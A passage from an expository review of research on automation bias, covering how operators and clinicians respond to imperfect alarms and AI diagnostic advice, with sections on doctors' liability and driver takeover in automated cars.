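The word on the screen made no difference. Students told they could check the advice made 3.84 commission errors out of a possible six, and those told they had to check it made 3.31, a difference small enough to be chance. Those who had learned about the bias made 2.59. Explaining the bias therefore prevented about a third of the commission errors, while ordering students to check achieved little. Neither reduced omission errors, perhaps because a missed event doesn't give the operator a moment at which to check, as a wrong instruction does.

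Accountability is another possible remedy, since people usually take more care over decisions they will have to justify. Mosier and colleagues told some of the professional pilots in their study that they would have to answer for how they used the automation, but this had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. However, pilots who already felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors.

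The researchers found the link between pilots' sense of accountability and their carefulness only after the event, so it may not be causal. Conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Better evidence comes from an experiment in 2000, in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reduced students' errors by making them accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. The obvious explanation for the difference between professional pilots and students is that the pilots already expect to answer for what they do, so an experimenter's questions add little. If so, the threat of prosecution may add little too, contrary to what Justice Miyakawa hoped in the Yaizu case, although a trial is a far greater threat than an interview after a simulator session.

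### Acting on an alarm and relaxing when it is silent

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer named two responses to an alarm system: compliance, which is acting as if there is a problem when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is acting as if there is none while it stays silent. For example, a pharmacist whose software flags dangerous doses complies by checking a flagged prescription, and relies on the software by moving on to the next prescription when no flag appears.

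The distinction between compliance and reliance matters because an alarm can be wrong in two ways. False alarms should make people comply less, which means they ignore alarms or respond late. Misses should make people rely less, which means they keep looking at the raw data and their other tasks suffer. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) tested this model in two experiments in which people flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the drone's systems with an imperfect aid.

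In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots performed a tracking task while a cockpit display warned them of conflicting traffic. As the researchers made false alerts more common, the students complied with the alerts less often and their tracking improved. An experimenter who looked only at the tracking scores would have concluded that the less accurate alarm was better for flying.

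Compliance and reliance are not fully independent. Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley found in 2007 that an aid prone to misses reduced only reliance, while an aid prone to false alarms reduced both and hurt overall performance more. This may be because people notice false alarms more easily. A false alarm interrupts them and they find nothing wrong, whereas they may never learn about a miss.

People also fail to adjust fully to a useless alarm. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) reports an experiment in which students looked for signals with the help of a warning light whose accuracy varied. They partly learned how useful the light was, but kept responding to a useless one until the end of the experiment. They found it hardest to ignore when it was integrated with the information they were judging.

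*Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors in a Simulated Drone Collision Avoidance Task* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the type of error still matters with a newer kind of advisory. People trusted a 70% accurate aid less than a perfect one, and their trust fell by a similar amount whether the aid erred through false alarms or misses. But the two kinds of error affected compliance and reliance differently. So a company can't learn whether its operators ignore an alarm or watch for what it misses just by asking how much they trust it.

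### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

False alarms are hard to avoid when the danger is rare, even with an alarm that seems excellent. Suppose an alarm looks for an event that is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. It sounds in 99% of the checks where the event is present (its sensitivity) and in 1% of those where it is absent (its false-alarm rate). About 10 of every 11 times it sounds, the event is absent.

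In 100,000 checks the event is present 100 times, and the alarm sounds for 99 of them. It is absent 99,900 times, and the alarm sounds for 999 of those. The operator therefore hears 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are real:

99 ÷ (99 + 999) = 0.09

The alarm is right about 9% of the time it sounds, but it misses only one event in the 98,902 checks where it does not sound. An operator who learns to disbelieve the alarm and rely on its silence has therefore understood it correctly.

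Better sensitivity would hardly help, because even if the alarm caught every event, only 9.1% of its alerts would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that figure to about 50%. But designers often reduce false alarms by making the alarm less sensitive, which causes more missed events.

Personal experience is a poor guide to such an alarm. If each alarm has a 9% chance of being real, about four in ten operators will find that their first ten are all false. They will have good reason to think the next one is probably false too, but that doesn't settle whether they should ignore it.

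### When to obey an alarm that is probably false

The answer depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the alarm is right, C_false the cost of following a false alarm, and C_miss the cost of ignoring a real one. An operator who follows the alarm loses C_false with probability 1 − p, and one who ignores it loses C_miss with probability p. Following is the better choice when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

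p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

| Cost of ignoring a real alarm, compared with following a false one | Follow if p is above | Follow an alarm that is right 9% of the time? |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | No |
| 5 times as high | 17% | No |
| 20 times as high | 4.8% | Yes |
| 1,000 times as high | 0.1% | Yes |

For the alarm in the example, the choice changes when ignoring a real alarm is about ten times as harmful as following a false one. An operator can consistently believe that most alarms are false and still obey this one, because the decision depends on the harm from each error as well as on p. A pilot may have noticed that many resolution advisories (RAs) call for a level-off that the crew was about to make anyway. The pilot should still obey, because an unnecessary manoeuvre usually does little harm compared with a collision.

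The loss from following a false alarm is not always small, for example if the advisory tells a crew to abandon a landing or shut down an engine. The probability should also reflect everything the operator knows, including the other instruments. The formula also leaves out checking, which may be the best choice if it is quick. If following a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit and ignoring a real one causes a loss of 100, always following an alarm that is right 9% of the time causes an average loss of 0.91 units. A conclusive check is worth making if it causes a smaller loss than that. A pharmacist who can open a patient's chart should usually do so, while a pilot with five seconds and no view of the other aircraft usually has no check worth making.

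The rule also changes how to judge the pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire warning. If leaving a burning engine running is 50 times as harmful as shutting down a healthy one, a 2% chance of fire justifies the shutdown. The shutdown alone is therefore weak evidence of bias. There is stronger evidence in the pilots' reports, because they remembered signs that did not exist and their actions did not match what they said about how much evidence they needed.

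### Does more automation make failures worse?

In the experiments described so far, the automation mostly either monitored or made recommendations. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues examined what happens as automation takes over more of the work by pooling 18 experiments that had compared different degrees of automation. The degree is higher when the machine covers later stages of Parasuraman and colleagues' model (from acquiring information to carrying out the action) or does more within a stage.

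While the automation worked, people with more of it performed better and had a lower workload. When it failed, they performed worse and knew less about what was going on. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. These losses were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing an action. If this holds for cockpits, a wrong resolution advisory should be harder to recover from than a wrong symbol on a traffic display.

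Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning questioned whether the predicted trade-off holds in real workplaces. They tested licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 that the experiment was not a proper test. They objected to the choice of automation and the measure of operators' awareness, and pointed out that the study did not measure routine performance and may have had too few participants. They added that the operators' own ratings did support the trade-off.

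These objections to one experiment are reasonable, but they do not provide the missing evidence from complex plants. Licensed operators work in teams, follow procedures and have years of training, all of which might reduce the effect of a failure. The lumberjack effect is well supported for tasks that people can learn in a laboratory in about an hour. Designers who want to apply it to a control room should treat it as a prediction to test there.

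### Is complacency just error with hindsight?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection in 2000, that even an operator who divides their attention sensibly between several displays will miss failures that occur between looks. To demonstrate complacency, an experimenter therefore has to work out how often an ideal observer would look at a display and show that people look less often. They argued that the well-known experiments had not done this.

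In Skitka's experiment, a gauge stayed in its red zone for ten seconds and then reset itself, and the trials lasted about 4,000 seconds in total. A student therefore had to look at the gauges about 400 times to be sure of catching all four gauge events that the aid missed. Nobody had told the students how much catching an event was worth compared with accurate tracking, so it is impossible to say how many looks were optimal.

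Still, looking less should have helped the students if they were wisely directing their attention elsewhere, but they did not track the target significantly better than the unaided group, and they reported just as much effort. This counts against that explanation, though it does not meet the benchmark that Moray and Inagaki wanted.

In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel extended the criticism of complacency to other popular explanations, such as loss of situation awareness. They argued that all of these explanations replace one label with another. For example, an investigator may attribute a crew's missed mode change to complacency when the only evidence of complacency is the missed mode change. No finding could count against such an explanation, and it does not help anyone prevent the next case.

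Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as scientific concepts. Researchers can measure them separately from the outcomes they are meant to explain, and can use them to make predictions that might fail. For complacency, the relevant measure is how people monitor. In a 2005 simulation by Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman, for example, an automated aid missed a conflict, and the air traffic controllers who also missed it had looked at the radar display less than those who caught it.

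The most direct answer to Moray and Inagaki came from an experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, also in 2008. Twenty-four people supervised a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. The experimenters knew which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis, so they could compare those with the readings people actually checked. Participants checked too few, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis were among those who had checked least. Participants who had experienced a few failures of the aid during training checked more afterwards, which suggests that exposing people to such failures is more useful than telling them to be vigilant.

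The reply succeeds for experiments of this kind, but it is much weaker for accident reports, because investigators rarely have eye-tracking data or an estimate of how often the crew ought to have checked. Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint remains fair whenever someone infers complacency from the accident alone. Looser definitions make this inference easier. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes automation bias as a tendency "to overly rely on AI systems". Without a standard for how much reliance is right, people can call reliance excessive only because something went wrong.

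### Advice from newer AI systems

The aids in the classic experiments did one thing, and their users could learn how often they failed. It is harder to judge how far to trust general-purpose AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2026) called its capabilities "jagged" because systems that excelled at some difficult tasks still failed at simpler ones. A user who has watched such a system solve hard problems will naturally be tempted to skip checking its work on easy ones, but success on the hard problems is not a reliable sign of success on the easy ones.

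In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues tested how 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. This is to be expected, because finding an error meant more work. Employers who ask reviewers to correct the errors they find, without giving them more time, risk the same result. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic characteristics, and participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate.

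Scepticism might help less when the system is more accurate. Gaube and colleagues point out that human oversight can introduce errors, for instance when a person overrides a correct output. The best reviewer would intervene when the AI is wrong and accept its output when it is right. In an experiment with many wrong suggestions, the first skill counts for more than the second.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people about using AI in everyday office work and collected 936 examples. People who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported thinking more critically. These results should be treated with caution because they rely on people's descriptions of their own thinking, and Mosier's pilots had false memories. The survey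 also did not measure whether the AI's output was right, so some of the people who thought less about it may have been sensible to save the effort.

Users may also misread what an AI system leaves out. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four language models 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated, dangerous finding. The models reported the dangerous finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. A parallel set of 36 driving scenarios produced a similar but weaker effect.

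Shin tested no human users, so the study does not show whether anyone would have missed the danger. But it identifies a case where reliance would be a mistake for a reason the older experiments did not include. The students' aid gave no alert when it failed to detect an event, and the students could learn roughly how often that happened. The models in Shin's study could report the finding but left it out because of how the question was worded, so a user who had tested them with broad questions would read too much into the absence of a warning after a narrow one. In a test with 24 scenarios, a separate AI check with an open-ended question recovered every omitted finding.

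## Doctors who receive diagnostic advice from AI

Doctors received automated advisories long before language models could suggest a diagnosis. Prescribing software has warned them for decades about allergies, drug interactions and excessive doses. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

### Alerts that doctors override

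Doctors can be right to override an alert. In 2014 Karen Nanji and colleagues published a study of about 157,000 alerts shown to American doctors and other prescribers outside hospitals. The prescribers overrode 53% of them, and the researchers judged about half of the overrides they sampled to be appropriate.

The share of overrides that were appropriate varied widely by type of alert. Prescribers overrode 77% of allergy alerts, and 92% of those overrides were appropriate. They overrode 78% of alerts about patients with poor kidney function, but only 12% of those overrides were appropriate. They dismissed mostly useless alerts and mostly useful ones at almost the same rate, which suggests that they were responding to the alert system as a whole.

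Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during the same visit. Alert fatigue may not fully explain the drop, because patients who trigger many reminders tend to have more complicated problems.

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is harder to detect in time because its early signs are vague and doctors need to treat it within hours. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis model, made by the records company Epic, on about 38,500 admissions to a Michigan hospital. Sepsis developed in 7% of them. The model raised an alert in 18% of all admissions, but only 12% of those alerts were correct, and it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the model and had not already been treated in time,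 so a doctor would have lost little by ignoring it.

Another system, TREWS, had better results at five American hospitals, where clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts. Roy Adams and colleagues reported in 2022 that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among sepsis patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but the study was not randomized, so staff may have confirmed alerts faster on calmer wards or for patients who were easier to treat.

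### When the advice is deliberately wrong

Newer systems suggest a diagnosis that the doctor can agree with. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms using suggestions that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

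| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Treating these figures as a measure of the harm from using AI would exaggerate that harm. Nobody classified the same mammograms without suggestions, so part of each gap may reflect help from correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones. An AI that was wrong 30% of the time would also be a poor product.

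In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced readers from England's breast screening programme examined 60 cases without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they made slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases when they used the AI.

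On 14 healthy cases that the AI had marked as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39%, up from 21% without it, which is the opposite of what automation bias would predict. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers concluded that readers may dismiss false alarms, and they urged makers to concentrate on reducing misses. But the unaided round always came first, so the study cannot rule out that readers simply became more reluctant to call women back in the second round, which would have produced both changes.

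An obvious way to prevent harm from wrong AI advice is to hide it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 American clinicians, who had to decide whether patients with acute breathing failure needed treatment for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. On the conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its predictions. A second group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of those predictions. Their accuracy was 55%, not significantly different from working without AI.

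But the message changed the kind of mistakes clinicians made. They failed to give a needed treatment in 42% of cases when the AI withheld its prediction, compared with 31% when they had no AI. Each had ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction could be positive or negative, yet many seem to have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent, which is reliance in Meyer's sense.

### Physicians with language models

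A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from erroneous AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

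Doctors who received only the original recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and doctors who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the cases in the second group came with flawed advice, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. Consulting the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

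A warning about the particular recommendation may work better than a general course. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians evaluated six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other, although the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

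The word "Verify" made no difference in Skitka's experiment, perhaps because it appeared beside every piece of advice, while the traffic light indicated which advice to doubt. But researchers had planted these errors in otherwise sound answers, and such errors may be easy for other models to detect. Language models trained on similar data may share the mistakes they make naturally, in which case the light would be green beside wrong advice.

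### Experience and time pressure

Experienced doctors are better at resisting wrong advice, but they also resist correct advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors accepted an AI's diagnosis that differed from their own 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. The AI was accurate enough that most rejections were mistakes. Across all ranks, clinicians' final diagnoses were correct only 32% of the time when they rejected its advice, compared with 96% when they accepted it.

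In Jabbour and colleagues' study, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points for physicians. The researchers did not test this difference statistically. The difference fits the other studies, but it may reflect confidence or professional rank as well as training.

Time pressure seems to affect the size of the errors more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Wrong AI estimates led the experts to overturn correct first judgements at a rate of about 7%. A time limit did not raise that rate, but under one the experts relied more on the AI and their mistaken estimates were further from the truth. Even so, their own first estimates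 influenced their final answers slightly more than the AI's did.

### Where AI advice improves results

Experiments with planted errors measure what happens when the AI is wrong, but whether it helps patients overall depends on how often it is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists worked with and without AI. The model was wrong in only 2.3% of 5,264 assisted diagnoses. With the AI, the pathologists corrected 477 of their unaided mistakes and got 32 diagnoses wrong that they had got right without it.

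The same trial shows how easy it is to overstate automation bias. When the AI was wrong, the pathologists' final diagnosis matched its mistake in 93 of 120 cases (78%), but in 81 of those 93 they had also been wrong without the AI. Following the AI can therefore explain at most 12 of the 93 errors.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, the accuracy of people reading X-rays rose by 13.4 points after they saw correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. An AI with those effects would improve overall accuracy if it was right more than 26% of the time (4.8 ÷ 18.2). For students, who gained 13.0 points from correct feedback and lost 9.6 from incorrect feedback, the threshold is 42%. Both thresholds are far below the 80% in Skitka's cockpit task. One likely reason is that these readers gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas Skitka's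 students could wait for the aid to announce an event.

Language models have had a more uneven record. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared access to GPT-4 with conventional resources in a trial with 50 physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% and 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, so the main problem was that physicians with access to GPT-4 failed to benefit from its good advice.

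Later trials did find a benefit. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that physicians diagnosed better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it first or used it as a second opinion, but they did no better than the AI alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. Their top three diagnoses included the correct one in 75% of consultations with AI and 62% without.

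When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if they could see it and 39% if they could not. This difference was not statistically significant, but the study had only 13 doctors, too few to rule out a real difference. The comparison favoured the AI because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the system.

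Doctors can do better than the AI advice they receive. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult cases on which the AI often performed badly. Always following the AI's single recommended treatment would have been optimal in 32% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose optimally in 56% of decisions, compared with 47% for physicians without AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

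They copied bad recommendations about as readily as good ones, so they were not simply better at detecting errors. When they did not copy a bad recommendation, they often chose a slightly different dose of fluids or blood-pressure drugs, usually a better plan. A few participants wrote that the advice had made them reconsider the patient. One remarked, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." Physicians made significantly worse decisions when given a list of treatments to avoid than when given the single recommendation, although the researchers had expected the list to leave more room for judgement.

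The evidence from real patients is strongest in cancer screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading by two radiologists. They also did 44% less reading. The AI also selected which mammograms needed two readers, so the gain did not come from its advice alone. The benefit looks smaller in colonoscopy. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, which covers about 17,600 procedures, reports that endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 29.5% of procedures with AI and 27.3% without. It found no difference in the detection of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind.

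### Do doctors lose their skill?

Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without use implies that a doctor who works with AI every day will do worse when it is switched off. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published the best-known evidence for this in 2025. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI at the end of 2021. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

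The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes at the centres, such as in the mix of patients, could have contributed to the drop. The Hospitalist reports that the drop was larger at centres with higher starting rates, which surprised the researchers because they had expected skilled doctors to be less affected. The same pattern would appear if some of those centres had unusually high rates by chance in the few months before the AI was introduced.

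In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the result but disputed what it meant. They argued that doctors may turn their attention to other parts of their job when a tool takes over one part, as people did with calculators, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the tool fails. They recommended regular sessions with the AI switched off, much like the hands-on periods Bainbridge suggested. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that it could not settle the question.

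A Norwegian trial has since tested the hypothesis and found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

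| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount with AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, their results once the AI was removed were almost the same as before.

The Norwegian trial was large enough to make a loss as big as the Polish one unlikely among experienced doctors. The odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 27% in the Polish study, and the Norwegian data are compatible with a fall of at most 24%. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths. The results for inexperienced doctors are less reassuring. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and all seven were still learning during the study, so their improvement could have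 hidden some loss of skill. Neither study followed doctors who had trained with AI from the start.

### When a doctor is liable

A doctor's liability for negligence after receiving advice from an AI depends partly on whether the advice was right and whether the doctor followed it.

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | The patient gets the right care and has no claim | The patient may be harmed. The doctor is liable if a competent colleague would have acted on the finding |
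| **Advice is wrong** | The patient may be harmed. The doctor is liable if a competent colleague would have noticed the mistake | The patient gets the right care and has no claim |

A doctor deciding whether to follow an AI's advice does not know whether it is correct. Courts have traditionally judged competence largely by what doctors usually do, and the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied this standard to AI in 2019. Suppose an AI recommends twice the usual dose of a cancer drug for a particular patient. An oncologist who gives the double dose and harms the patient has departed from usual practice and may well be liable. One who gives the usual dose is probably safe from liability, even if the AI was right and the patient dies for lack of the higher dose, so the oncologist's safest course is to reject the advice.

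In a breast screening programme the incentive can be reversed. Suppose the radiologists there normally call a woman back when the AI marks a region and they cannot explain the mark. A radiologist who dismisses such a mark and misses a cancer has departed from usual practice. Calling back a healthy woman causes her anxiety and further tests, but few patients would sue over it. The radiologist is therefore safest following the advice, even when it is probably a false alarm.

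The law is relying less on custom to judge whether doctors were negligent. English courts accept a practice that a responsible body of doctors supports, but since 1997 they have been able to reject one that has no logical basis. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence American judges, approved a standard of reasonable care under which a jury can find that a customary practice was negligent. Under such rules, doctors who ignore a proven AI because their colleagues also ignore it would have less protection.

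The experiments also make it harder to say what a competent colleague would have noticed. Very experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the images for which Dratsch and colleagues gave them a wrong suggestion. A doctor accused of accepting bad advice could use such results to argue that most colleagues would have made the same mistake. A patient's lawyer could reply that a mistake is not excused by being common, and that the doctor could have checked the image.

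### What mock jurors think

Ordinary people do not apply the custom rule as strictly as the theory suggests. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice, after which the patient was harmed. Accepting advice to give standard care protected the doctor, but rejecting advice to give unusual care and giving standard care instead did not offer similar protection. The oncologist who refuses the double dose may therefore face a greater risk of being found liable by a jury than the custom rule implies.

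In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults whether a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or a lung cancer had failed to meet the duty of care. In some versions of the case an AI had flagged the abnormality, and in others the AI had missed it too. Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
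|---|---|---|
| It also found nothing | 50% | 64% |
| It also found nothing, and is wrong in 1% of such cases | 34% | 56% |
| It flagged the abnormality | 73% | 79% |
| It flagged the abnormality, and half of its flags are false | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist fared 23 points worse in the brain bleed case and 15 points worse in the lung cancer case after overlooking something the AI had flagged. The radiologist did not fare significantly better when the AI also missed the abnormality than when there was no AI. Information about false alarms removed the disadvantage in the brain bleed case but made little difference in the lung cancer case. A hospital that records how often its AI raises false alarms may therefore be able to help a doctor who reasonably dismissed an alarm.

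Participants answered alone and online, without hearing witnesses or deliberating, so the percentages do not predict verdicts. They also already knew that the abnormality was real. A radiologist who dismissed 49 flags correctly and one wrongly that day would face a jury only because of the wrong one. Radiologists who expect this have a reason to call back nearly everyone the AI flags, which would reduce the benefit of having a person check.

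### Doctor, hospital or maker

Medical boards have given clearer answers than the courts. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American bodies that license doctors, advised that a doctor who uses AI remains responsible for the care. It said doctors should be able to explain why they followed an AI's recommendation, and should document their reasons if they depart from it. Britain's General Medical Council also holds doctors responsible for decisions they make with AI. A Texas law in force since September 2025 allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell their patients they are using it.

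These positions are easy to state and ensure that somebody answers to the patient. But they assume that the doctor can judge the advice, and physicians in the Pakistani trial often failed to do so after 20 hours of training. Documenting a reason for every departure from the advice also takes time, while agreeing takes almost none, so the paperwork may push busy doctors to agree.

American device law makes a similar assumption. Under a 2016 statute, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. Independent review is a sensible test for a tool that cites a guideline, but a doctor can read a language model's fluent explanation without being able to tell whether it is true.

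Courts have decided few relevant cases. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha searched American decisions for a 2024 article and found 51 about injuries involving software in health care, most of them about conventional programs. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) still describes accountability for harm from AI-assisted diagnosis as "philosophically and legally unresolved". Judges are therefore likely to begin with the ordinary rules on negligence and defective products.

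Under those rules the doctor is the easiest person to sue, because the patient can point to a decision and find an expert to criticise it. The hospital is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, but many American doctors are independent contractors. A hospital can also be negligent itself if it buys an unsuitable system, fails to check how the system performs on local patients, or leaves staff too little time to review its output. Mello and Guha warn that software makers can use their contracts to shift liability to the buyer, so hospitals may bear more of the cost than they expect.

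The software's maker is harder to hold liable. American courts have sometimes hesitated to treat software as a product, and a maker can argue that its duty was to warn the doctor, who then made the decision. Regulatory approval gives some devices broad protection from injury claims, but most medical AI has come to market by a quicker route that gives much less. Suits can reach trial. In 2022 a federal appeals court revived a claim that the design of Cerner's ordering software had contributed to a patient's brain injury. That case concerned how the software scheduled a doctor's order, which is easier to explain to a jury than why a neural network missed a tumour.

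In the European Union, a new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured patient can claim from the maker without proving negligence. The patient still has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but a court can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The maker owes the patient the same amount even if the doctor who accepted the advice contributed to the injury.

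## Drivers who must take over when the car asks, or when it fails to ask

A driver whose car hands back control at 70 mph has a few seconds to take over, whereas a doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis can usually look at the scan again. In many cars, the driver must also notice when something is wrong.

### Supervising the car or waiting to be called

Engineers sort driving automation into numbered levels. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and be ready to step in at once. At Level 3 the driver may read a book or watch a video, but must take over when the car asks. William Widen and Philip Koopman point out in *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (JURIST, 2023) that the level depends on what the manufacturer intended, so drivers of two cars that behave alike on the road can have different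 duties.

A Level 2 driver has to stay alert for something that rarely happens, which people did badly in the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited. A Level 3 driver doesn't have to keep watch, but when the car asks, must put down a book, say, and work out what the traffic is doing without having followed it. The car also has to recognise in time that it is reaching its limits. The UN rule for automated lane keeping gives the driver 10 seconds to respond. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the rule now allows, a car covers about 360 metres in that time.

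Prototypes blur the distinction. Uber's test cars were meant to become Level 4 vehicles, which need no human driver, but until then the company relied on an employee in the driving seat to catch the system's mistakes. That employee had the same job as a Level 2 driver, but in a prototype that was expected to fail.

### How long a takeover takes

In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of drivers taking back control. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

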